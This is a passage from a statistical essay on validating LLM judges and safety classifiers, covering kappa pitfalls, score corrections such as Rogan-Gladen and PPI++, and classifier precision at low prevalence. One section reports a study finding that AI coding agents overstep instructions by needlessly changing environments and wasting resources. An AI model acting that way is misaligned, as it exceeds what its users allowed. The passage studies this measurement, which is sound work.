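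Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the share of cases on which the judge gave a definite answer, because a kappa of 0.7 from a judge that abstains 40% of the time isn't comparable to the same kappa from one that abstains 5% of the time.

Ties cause the same problem when a judge compares two responses. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested instructions meant to stop judges from favouring answers just for displaying citations. In 100 of the test pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out part of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the more complete answer in 91 of these pairs.

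One instruction was to put correctness first and ignore presentation. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so 79% of the time. Both called all other pairs ties, so both would score 100% if ties were excluded. The strictest instruction was to call a tie whenever both final answers were right and the answers differed only in presentation or supporting detail. GPT-5.5 then chose the better answer 2% of the time and almost never chose the worse one, so it would still appear nearly perfect if ties were excluded.

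### Pooling several criteria

When a judge answers several questions about each response, each question has its own agreement table. Researchers can add the tables together and calculate one kappa, average the separate kappas, or combine the answers about each response into an overall verdict and measure agreement on that verdict.

In another example from Rao and Callison-Burch, 80% of responses meet criterion A, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.9. Only 5% meet criterion B, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but they estimate that combining the two criteria's tables would give a kappa of about 0.85. The exact figure is 0.89 if the judge and the person say "met" equally often on each criterion. A reader who saw only the pooled kappa could not tell that the judge did poorly on criterion B.

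Pooling can even reward a judge that never reads the responses. Suppose it always answers "met" for A and "not met" for B. Its kappa on each criterion is zero, as it is for any rater who gives a single label. But over the two criteria together it agrees with the person 87.5% of the time. It answers "met" half the time overall, so chance agreement is 50% and the pooled kappa is 0.75. The judge has earned this entirely by knowing which criterion responses usually meet. (The pooling method that Moons and Vandervieren describe avoids the problem by averaging the criteria's chance agreements, which gives this judge zero.)

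Gemini, the best judge in the psychosis study, had the same kappa, 0.75, across seven pooled questions. It did read the replies, but some of that agreement could come from differences between the questions in how often the answer is "yes". Reese and colleagues also report agreement for each criterion separately, which is better evidence of whether the judge can recognise a particular fault.

Pooling also makes a sample look larger than it is. The psychosis study's 448 judgements cover 64 replies to 16 messages, and a judge that misunderstands one message may get several questions wrong for all four replies to it. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole responses rather than single judgements. For the psychosis study, resampling whole messages would be safer.

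### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa is *Reliability without Validity* by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026). They ran 21 judges from nine providers on three established benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements. In all three benchmarks, the judge chooses between two responses. MT-Bench uses expert preferences and allows ties, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, and RewardBench pairs a chosen response with a rejected one.

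The last row of the table gives the gap that would be expected if every label were equally common. The calculation is explained below.

| Average over 21 judges | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,391 | 350 | 2,981 |
| Raw agreement | 83.1% | 79.1% | 91.2% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Lowest and highest kappa | 0.38–0.51 | 0.27–0.88 | 0.62–0.90 |
| Gap, in points | 38.6 | 23.7 | 10.2 |
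| Gap expected with balanced labels | 8.5 | 20.9 | 8.8 |

Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and found it for every judge on every benchmark. They conclude that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate, and recommend making kappa or alpha the headline figure. But any judge that makes mistakes will show a gap, as they acknowledge when they call it a direct consequence of Cohen's formula. Rearranging that formula gives its size:

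raw agreement − kappa = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

The first factor is the judge's error rate, and the rest depends only on chance agreement. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half and the gap equals the error rate. With three equally common labels, it is one third and the gap is half the error rate.

JudgeBench and RewardBench roughly fit this pattern. Their gaps are slightly larger than their average error rates, which are 20.9 and 8.8 points. On these benchmarks, kappa adds little information to raw agreement. MT-Bench does not fit the pattern, because its gap is more than four times what three balanced labels would produce.

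Norman and colleagues' explanation is wrong. They say that MT-Bench's labels are balanced among A, B and tie, that chance agreement is about one third, and that 85% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. With chance agreement of one third, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it.

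A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues' raw agreement excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include ties. They don't say so outright, but they calculate kappa with the standard formula against the human labels, and their appendix lists MT-Bench as a benchmark with three labels.

The reported values of Krippendorff's alpha suggest that ties are included in the kappa calculation. Alpha pools the label frequencies of the judge and the humans, so it falls below kappa when they use the labels at different rates. On RewardBench, which has no ties, alpha and kappa are identical to three decimals for all 21 judges. On MT-Bench, alpha is lower than kappa for all 21, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favours neither position. This would happen if people answered "tie" much more often than the judges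 did.

If the kappa calculation includes ties and chance agreement is one third, an average kappa of 0.44 means judges and people agreed on about 63% of all comparisons. About 20 points of the 38.6-point gap would then come from including ties and 18.5 from correcting for chance. The judges' main weakness on MT-Bench would be that they seldom recognise ties, which is a separate problem from chance agreement.

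Some results on JudgeBench also don't fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time, but its kappa is 0.841 rather than the 0.93 expected with balanced labels. Imbalanced labels can't be the cause, because the gap between Qwen 3 8B's agreement and kappa is 35.6 points, which nearly equals its error rate of 35.5%, as it should with balanced labels. Perhaps some of Gemini's answers were counted differently for agreement than for kappa. The full table of counts for each judge would show whether they were.

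### Rankings, positions and repeated runs

Norman and colleagues' other findings don't depend on this explanation. For example, they found that a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicts its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 ranked 17th and 5th. Their MT-Bench kappas were only 0.035 apart (0.465 and 0.430), so the gap in their ranks there means little. On JudgeBench, Llama's kappa was 0.283 and Minimax's was 0.715. A developer who chose between them using MT-Bench would probably pick Llama, which is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

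Kappa can depend entirely on how a test is set up. The standard code for loading RewardBench pairs into a test of LLM judges always puts the chosen response in position A, so the right answer is always "A". Because the answer key, which is one of the two raters, then contains only one label, kappa is zero however good the judge is. A judge that always answered "A" would have raw agreement of 100%. The script supplied with the benchmark avoids this problem by randomising the order.

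Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that kappa on RewardBench would be no higher than 0.05. When they put the responses in random order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. In a test like this, "A" and "B" indicate only position, so randomising the order and comparing accuracy with 50% is enough.

They also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same comparisons, with the responses in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with an alpha between runs of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it was also the most biased towards one position. Swapping the two responses changed its verdict in 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons, compared with 4% and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. A judge's agreement with itself is therefore not a substitute for measuring its agreement with people. The judges' preference for longer answers, a common worry in earlier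 studies, was negligible, with correlations of about 0.01 or less between length and verdict.

### Near-zero kappa for rare violations

Agreement is harder to report for rare behaviour, because raw agreement and kappa can support opposite conclusions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI coding agents overstep their instructions. An LLM judge decided, for instance, whether an agent had changed its software environment unnecessarily or wasted computing resources. To validate the judge, three annotators labelled 200 runs, with each label decided by majority vote.

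The paper reports that LLM judges agree strongly with people on three of its four questions, and gives the kappas in an appendix. The last two columns below are reconstructed from the published percentages and kappas. With 200 runs, only one set of human totals fits these figures for all three judges.

| Question and judge | Agreement | Kappa | Rarer label given correctly | Given wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
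| **Read the right files?** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 | 23 or 24 of 29 | 1 or 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 2 of 29 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 29 | 1 |
| **Changed the environment?** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 51 |
| **Wasted resources?** | | | | |
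| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0 of 3 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 103 |

The low kappas fairly describe the judges' performance, although Do and colleagues attribute them largely to the prevalence paradox. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 85.5%, 99.5% and 98.5% on the three questions. Only Gemini beat this baseline, and only on the file reading question. On the other two questions, Gemini and Claude found none of the violations that people had found.

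They are much weaker evidence of how good the judges are, because the sample contained one violation of one kind and three of the other. Finding none of three violations is consistent with a sensitivity of up to 56%. The sample is more useful for measuring false alarms. Gemini flagged 14 runs for changing the environment, and none of those flags matched the human labels. Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement, at least on the resources question. The annotators were told to label ambiguous cases there as acceptable, but the judge's prompt has no such rule.

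The false alarms matter because Do and colleagues chose Gemini as the judge for their main results, including the finding that an agent needlessly changed its environment in 53% of its runs on one group of tasks. The sample's false-alarm rate of 7% wouldn't produce a figure that high, but the rate could differ between agents and tasks. The 92.5% agreement in the validation therefore gives little support for the 53% figure.

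### Leaving kappa out

In their debiasing study, Zhao and colleagues report raw agreement, PABAK and AC1, but omit kappa on the grounds that it is known to collapse on skewed labels. These figures measure agreement between two human annotators, whose labels were then used to test the judges.

| Set of pairs | Number | Agreement | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good answers | 200 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
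| Slight difference in quality | 100 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Moderate difference in quality | 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

There was no reason to leave out kappa for the third set, which supports the study's main claim. The annotators agreed on every pair and used more than one label, so kappa is 1.00 no matter how skewed the labels were.

For the first set, kappa would have been about 0.1. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 184 of the 200 pairs, and both called 183 of those equivalent. At least one of them saw a difference in 17 pairs, and they agreed on only one of those, which the AC1 of 0.92 does not show.

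This would be a serious weakness if someone wanted to use the same annotators to find the pairs that are not equivalent. But the study only needed to show that most of its pairs were equivalent, and the count of 183 out of 200 is good evidence for that.

### Reporting several measures

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha throughout their study of safety judges. The table shows how much the six judges agreed with one another on GPT-4o Mini's English responses.

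| Question | Advice and automated decisions: agreement | Alpha | Violence, self-harm and crime: agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

Percent agreement and alpha are more informative together than either is alone. The judges agreed on helpfulness 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 in the first and 0.78 in the second. Almost all the verdicts in the first group were the same, so the high agreement there is little evidence that the judges can tell helpful responses from unhelpful ones. For cultural sensitivity in the second group, both agreement and alpha were low, so skewed labels can't explain the low alpha.

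Even together, the two figures don't show which judges disagree or in which direction. Much of the disagreement about safety in the first group came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The paper also plots the share of responses that each judge called unsafe, which does show this.

These figures also can't show which judge is right, because the study has no human labels. Haiku could be the only judge applying a sensible standard, or the only one that misinterpreted the question. GPT-4o Mini wrote the responses and was also one of the judges. In the group on advice and automated decisions, it gave the same answer to the safety question for every response in all six languages, so its agreement with itself was 100% and its alpha was undefined. Neither result shows whether it could recognise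 an unsafe response.

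## Correcting a model's score for its judge's errors

A developer who has validated an LLM judge usually runs it on thousands of new responses and publishes the share it marks as unsafe or as correct. That share differs from the true rate unless the judge's false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out. If the developer knew exactly how often the judge made each kind of error, they could calculate the true rate with simple algebra. But developers estimate these error rates from a limited number of human labels, and poor estimates can make the corrected score less accurate than the raw one.

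### Where a judge overstates and where it understates

The earlier formula for the rate a judge reports can be written out as follows, where x is the true rate:

reported rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

False alarms raise the reported rate by (1 − specificity) × (1 − x), and misses lower it by (1 − sensitivity) × x. These are equal when

x = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

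Below this crossing point, false alarms outnumber misses and the judge overstates the rate. Above it, the judge understates the rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With right answers as the positive class, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, so the crossing point is 0.3/0.4, or 75% accuracy.

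| True accuracy | 40% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the judge reports | 54% | 75% | 87% |

The judge flatters the weak model by 14 points and marks the strong one down by 8.

The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96, so its crossing point is 0.04/0.24, or about 17% unsafe. Only 5% of the chatbot's responses are unsafe, but the judge flags 7.8%, which makes the chatbot look less safe than it is. In an adversarial test where 60% of responses were unsafe, the judge would flag 49.6%, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

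Errors like these can also put models in the wrong order, even when the judge usually agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with the true labels 95% of the time, its raw scores guarantee the right order for two models only when they are more than 10 points apart, unless more is known about the judge's errors.

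They also describe a case where the ranking of models reverses completely. Suppose a judge marks yes/no questions against its own answers, and every model gets right all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. A model then loses a point for each extra right answer, because it differs from the judge's, so the best model ranks last.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula for the reported rate to find x:

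corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the running example, the calculation has two steps:

1. Subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported rate: 7.8% − 4% = 3.8%.
2. Divide by Youden's J, which is 0.76: 3.8% / 0.76 = 5.0%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the method assumes the judge does better than random guessing, meaning that J is above zero.

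The correction was guaranteed to give exactly 5%, because the reported rate and the error rates came from the same 1,000 responses. It is useful when the judge evaluates responses that nobody has labelled. If the judge flagged 8.1% of 20,000 new responses from the same chatbot, the corrected rate would be (8.1 − 4) / 0.76, or 5.4%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decided which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a labelled set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. If only a few per cent of pairs are similar, that uncertainty could be as large as the share itself. To account for this, the study recalculates the correction 10,000 times, each time with resampled papers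 and newly drawn error rates. The study notes that it couldn't test whether the judge's error rates also apply to pairs in which both reviewers were human, because the labelled set contained none.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate has three sources of sampling error: the n responses that only the judge has read, the labelled safe responses that give the specificity, and the labelled unsafe responses that give the sensitivity. Writing r for the reported rate and x for the corrected one,

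standard error = (1/J) × √[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/(number labelled safe) + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/(number labelled unsafe) ]

Lee and colleagues calculate their 95% interval after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the counts behind the reported rate. This keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when the judge happens to make no errors on a small labelled set.

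In the running example, with 8.1% of 20,000 new responses flagged, the interval is 3.6% to 7.3%. Judging more responses would hardly narrow it, because the new responses contribute less than a tenth of the variance. About three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, even though it uses 950 labels. Safe responses are so common that a small error in the false-alarm rate shifts the result substantially.

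This affects how developers should choose responses for labelling. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

(number labelled negative) / (number labelled positive) ≈ (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

They suggest first labelling about ten responses of each kind to get rough error rates for this formula. For the example judge, with r = 7.8%, the formula gives about five safe responses for each unsafe one. The exact optimum is closer to nine. The formula's ratio is too low mainly because it uses the reported rate, r, when the true rate is 5%. A labelled set that was half unsafe would give a better estimate of sensitivity, but it would make the interval for the corrected rate about a quarter wider than the natural mix of 950 safe to 50 unsafe would.

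Developers can't find the extra unsafe responses just by taking ones the judge has flagged. The judge caught all of those by definition, so its sensitivity would look too high.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They treated the votes as the truth, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and estimated how often each of six models won. In each of 100 trials, they estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the comparisons. The raw win rates were wrong for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. GPT-4 won 85.0% of its comparisons and Claude-v1 won 78.6%, so intervals that wide would often fail to distinguish them.

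### Whether to use the judge at all

The 1,000 human labels in the running example can be used to estimate the unsafe rate without the judge. Fifty of the labeled responses were unsafe, so the estimate is 5%, with an interval of 3.8% to 6.5%. This interval is narrower than the corrected judge's, even though the judge scored 20,000 more responses.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge would do better than human labels alone, assuming it can score unlimited responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. If both are 0.90, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. For a harm that occurs in 5% of responses, both must be at least about 0.96. The example judge would do better only for chatbots that give unsafe responses between about 10% and 69% of the time.

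None of the seven judges placed on this scale for Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers.

The comparison slightly understates the value of judges, because the Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It discards the information in how many of the labelled responses were unsafe.

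### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the rate from both human labels and the judge's verdicts. The human labels must come from a random sample of the responses being evaluated.

1. Calculate the share of the unlabelled responses that the judge flags. In the example, this is 8.1%.
2. Calculate how far the judge's rate was from the human rate on the labelled sample. The judge flagged 7.8% and people flagged 5.0%, so it was 2.8 points too high.
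3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The estimate is 5.3%.

The same estimate can be written as the human rate plus an adjustment for the judge's higher flagging rate on the new responses: 5.0 + (8.1 − 7.8). A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled responses)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler shows that a weight of 1/J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate. PPI++ uses the weight that minimises the variance. When the labelled sample is random, a difference of 0.3 points in flagging is probably luck, and the best weight depends on how much a flag raises the probability that a response is unsafe. In the example, 51% of flagged responses are unsafe and 1% of unflagged ones are, so each extra flag means about half an extra unsafe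 response. The best weight is therefore about 0.5, or 0.48 after allowing for the limited number of unlabelled responses.

The table compares the four estimates for 1,000 labels and 20,000 unlabelled responses. The last column gives the number of human labels that would be equally precise on their own. (These are new calculations from the published variance formulas.)

| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin, in points | Equivalent human labels |
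|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0% | ±1.35 | 1,000 |
| PPI++ | 0.48 | 5.1% | ±1.08 | 1,570 |
| PPI | 1 | 5.3% | ±1.40 | 930 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.32 | 5.4% | ±1.79 | 570 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally for the three corrections. With yes/no labels and large samples, no standard estimator has a lower variance than PPI++. Ordinary PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

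They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. An interval 96 points wide rules out almost no possible win rate. For some pairs of models, the intervals from raw scores never contained the true win rate.

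But the textbook formula gives intervals of only about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes in each labelled sample alone. The judges therefore seem to have added no precision, which isn't surprising given that their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

If PPI++ knew the best weight to give the judge, it couldn't do worse than human labels alone, since it could set the weight to zero. But it has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that this adds error, so PPI++ helps only if the sample is large enough, given how well the judge's labels correlate with human ones. If the correlation is zero, PPI++ is always worse than ignoring the judge.

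The gain is also limited. With unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts (the Matthews correlation for yes/no labels). Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can more than double the effective number of human labels. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Judges therefore save the least labelling on the newest and strongest models, where expert labels are the most expensive.

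*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not using one if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, each label is as informative as about one and a half labels without the judge. The example judge's ρ² is 0.38, just below that threshold. The paper also advises developers to choose the responses to label at random, and never to adjust the judge's prompt using the labels that will later correct it, because the judge's errors would then look smaller than they are.

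Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition. That may be enough when both outcomes are common. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain one or two unsafe responses on average, and none about a fifth of the time.

### Using labels from another model

Labelling a fresh sample for every new model is expensive, so developers may want to reuse an old labelled set. PPI++ isn't suited to such reuse. Suppose a developer uses the 1,000 labels from the running example to evaluate a second chatbot that gives unsafe responses 20% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 19.2% of all the chatbot's responses. Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer, (19.2 − 4) / 0.76 = 20%, while PPI gives 16.4% and PPI++ about 10%.

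PPI++ errs because it treats the extra flags as mostly luck, when they come from a real difference between the chatbots. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of right answers differed between the labelled set and the test, and only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

This advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on both models. Fiedler derived what happens if it doesn't. When a developer corrects one model's score with error rates measured on another, the corrected rate is off by

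[x × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − x) × (difference in specificity)] / J

where x is the true rate for the model being corrected, each difference is that model's value minus the other's, and J comes from the model that supplied the error rates. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch. With a J of 0.76, the error is 1.3 times the mismatch, and with a J of 0.1, it is ten times as large.

The biology questions on which Fiedler found such different J values for two models show how badly this can go wrong. They come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on the test questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Two judges marked the models' reasoning without seeing their final answers, and the answer key stood in for human labels on a random third of the questions. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma 3's lead in points, with 95%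 intervals.

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
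| PPI++, separate labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers made the mistake two to three times as large. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 60.5% of Qwen's wrong answers. The correction subtracted 60.5 from 69.9 and divided the remaining 9.4 points by the judge's J on Qwen's answers, 0.38. This gave Gemma 3 an accuracy of about 24%, when its true accuracy was 77%. The estimate was too low mainly because the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

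Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but greatly overstated its lead. An unlucky split probably explains much of the overstatement. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 led by about 12.6 points on the labelled questions, and PPI++ relies mainly on the labels when the judges are this weak.

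Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two with its interval, before applying the same error rates to both. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference included zero. The two models were only 0.3 points apart in mathematics, yet with Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

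### When the uncorrected score is the safer report

Correcting a score removes bias but adds noise, and with few labels the noise can be worse than the bias. The example judge's raw score is 2.8 points too high. With 1,000 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, so correcting is clearly better. With about 100 labels, the standard error is also 2.8 points, and with fewer than that the raw score will usually be closer to the truth. Even then, an estimate from 100 random human labels alone, taken from the same chatbot, would have a standard error of 2.2 points and be better than both. The raw score is the better choice mainly when the labels come from somewhere else or include too few examples of one class.

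*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. For MovieLens, a collection of films, the labelled set contained only three items that weren't in the catalogue, so the estimate of the judge's specificity depended on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main results and published the corrected rates alongside them.

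Raw scores can also be better than corrected ones for ranking models, provided the judge is good and treats the models alike. Lee and colleagues checked how often each method put all six Chatbot Arena models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of comparisons labelled | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
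| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores were already nearly in the right order, and a correction based on 10% of the comparisons mostly added noise. With 40% labelled, correction worked better. The raw scores did worse in that row partly because fewer comparisons were left to score. A developer without trusted labels can't tell whether a judge is more like GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3 Flash, so GPT-4.1's result at 10% is no reason to skip the labelling.

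A raw comparison can also look right by accident. With Mistral Large as the judge on MMLU-Pro's law questions, Gemma 3 had a raw accuracy of 72% and Qwen 70%, while their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The difference between the models was almost exactly right, although both raw scores were more than twice the true ones.

Arawjo argues that researchers should always correct a judge's scores before testing for a difference between groups, however well the judge agrees with people. In his example, six judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average agreed with two human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. The raw scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did a PPI-corrected test using 30 labelled essays per topic (p = 0.31). When he redrew the labelled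 essays 300 times, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as using only the 30 human labels per topic.

His argument is convincing for significance tests, because collecting more verdicts shrinks the random error but not the judge's bias, so a large enough study will eventually find the bias significant. It is less convincing against publishing a raw rate that is labelled as the share of responses the judge flagged, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity beside it. For a rare harm, that rate usually overstates the true one, so publishing it is unlikely to make a chatbot look safer than it is. If the example judge flags 4.4% of a chatbot's responses, the true unsafe rate is probably about 0.5%. The raw rate would still be a poor way to track progress, since about nine in ten of those flags are false alarms, which would remain however safe the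 chatbot became.

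## Safety classifiers when harmful cases are rare

A developer who uses a classifier to block responses or send them to a human reviewer needs to know its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how common harmful responses are, so the precision measured on a test set applies only where they are equally common.

The formula takes one step to derive. Of all responses, a share prevalence × sensitivity are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

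precision = prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The table applies this to 100,000 responses read by the example judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96.

| Share of responses that are harmful | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 2,000 | 3,800 | 3,980 | 3,998 |
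| Precision | 95% | 51% | 9% | 1% |

Odds give the same result more quickly. The judge flags 80% of harmful responses and 4% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a response is harmful by 20. If 0.05% of responses are harmful, those odds start at 1 to 1,999, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 100.

When harms are rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity, also called the false-positive rate) than on sensitivity. If 0.5% of responses are harmful, a judge that flags 4% of harmless responses has a precision of only 11% even if it catches every harmful one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4% would raise precision to 50%, even if the judge caught only 80% of harmful responses.

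A balanced test set hides how many of a classifier's alarms would be false when harmful cases are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, a single detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be 57%. An ensemble's would be 13%, because its false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply that the ensemble catches about 6% more synthetic images than the single detector. On a test set that was half synthetic, the two precisions would be 99% and 94%, and a developer might well choose the ensemble for its slightly better detection.

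### What a false alarm costs

Low precision is a problem only if the drawbacks of false alarms outweigh the harm that correct flags prevent. When 0.5% of responses are harmful, the example judge raises about ten false alarms for each harmful response it catches. Acting on its flags is worthwhile if catching one harmful response matters more than avoiding ten false alarms. When 0.05% are harmful, the ratio is 100 to one.

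How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. Saving a conversation for later analysis does almost no harm, and a reviewer may need a minute to dismiss a harmless one. Refusing a harmless request leaves the user without an answer, so a system that blocks automatically needs higher precision than one that only alerts people. A developer may still accept many wrongful refusals to prevent a severe harm. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

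Developers sometimes consider how much each kind of error matters when they choose a threshold, the score above which a classifier raises an alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main classifiers are probes, small models that read the internal activations of the model they protect. Because attacks are very rare, the researchers gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate when they chose thresholds.

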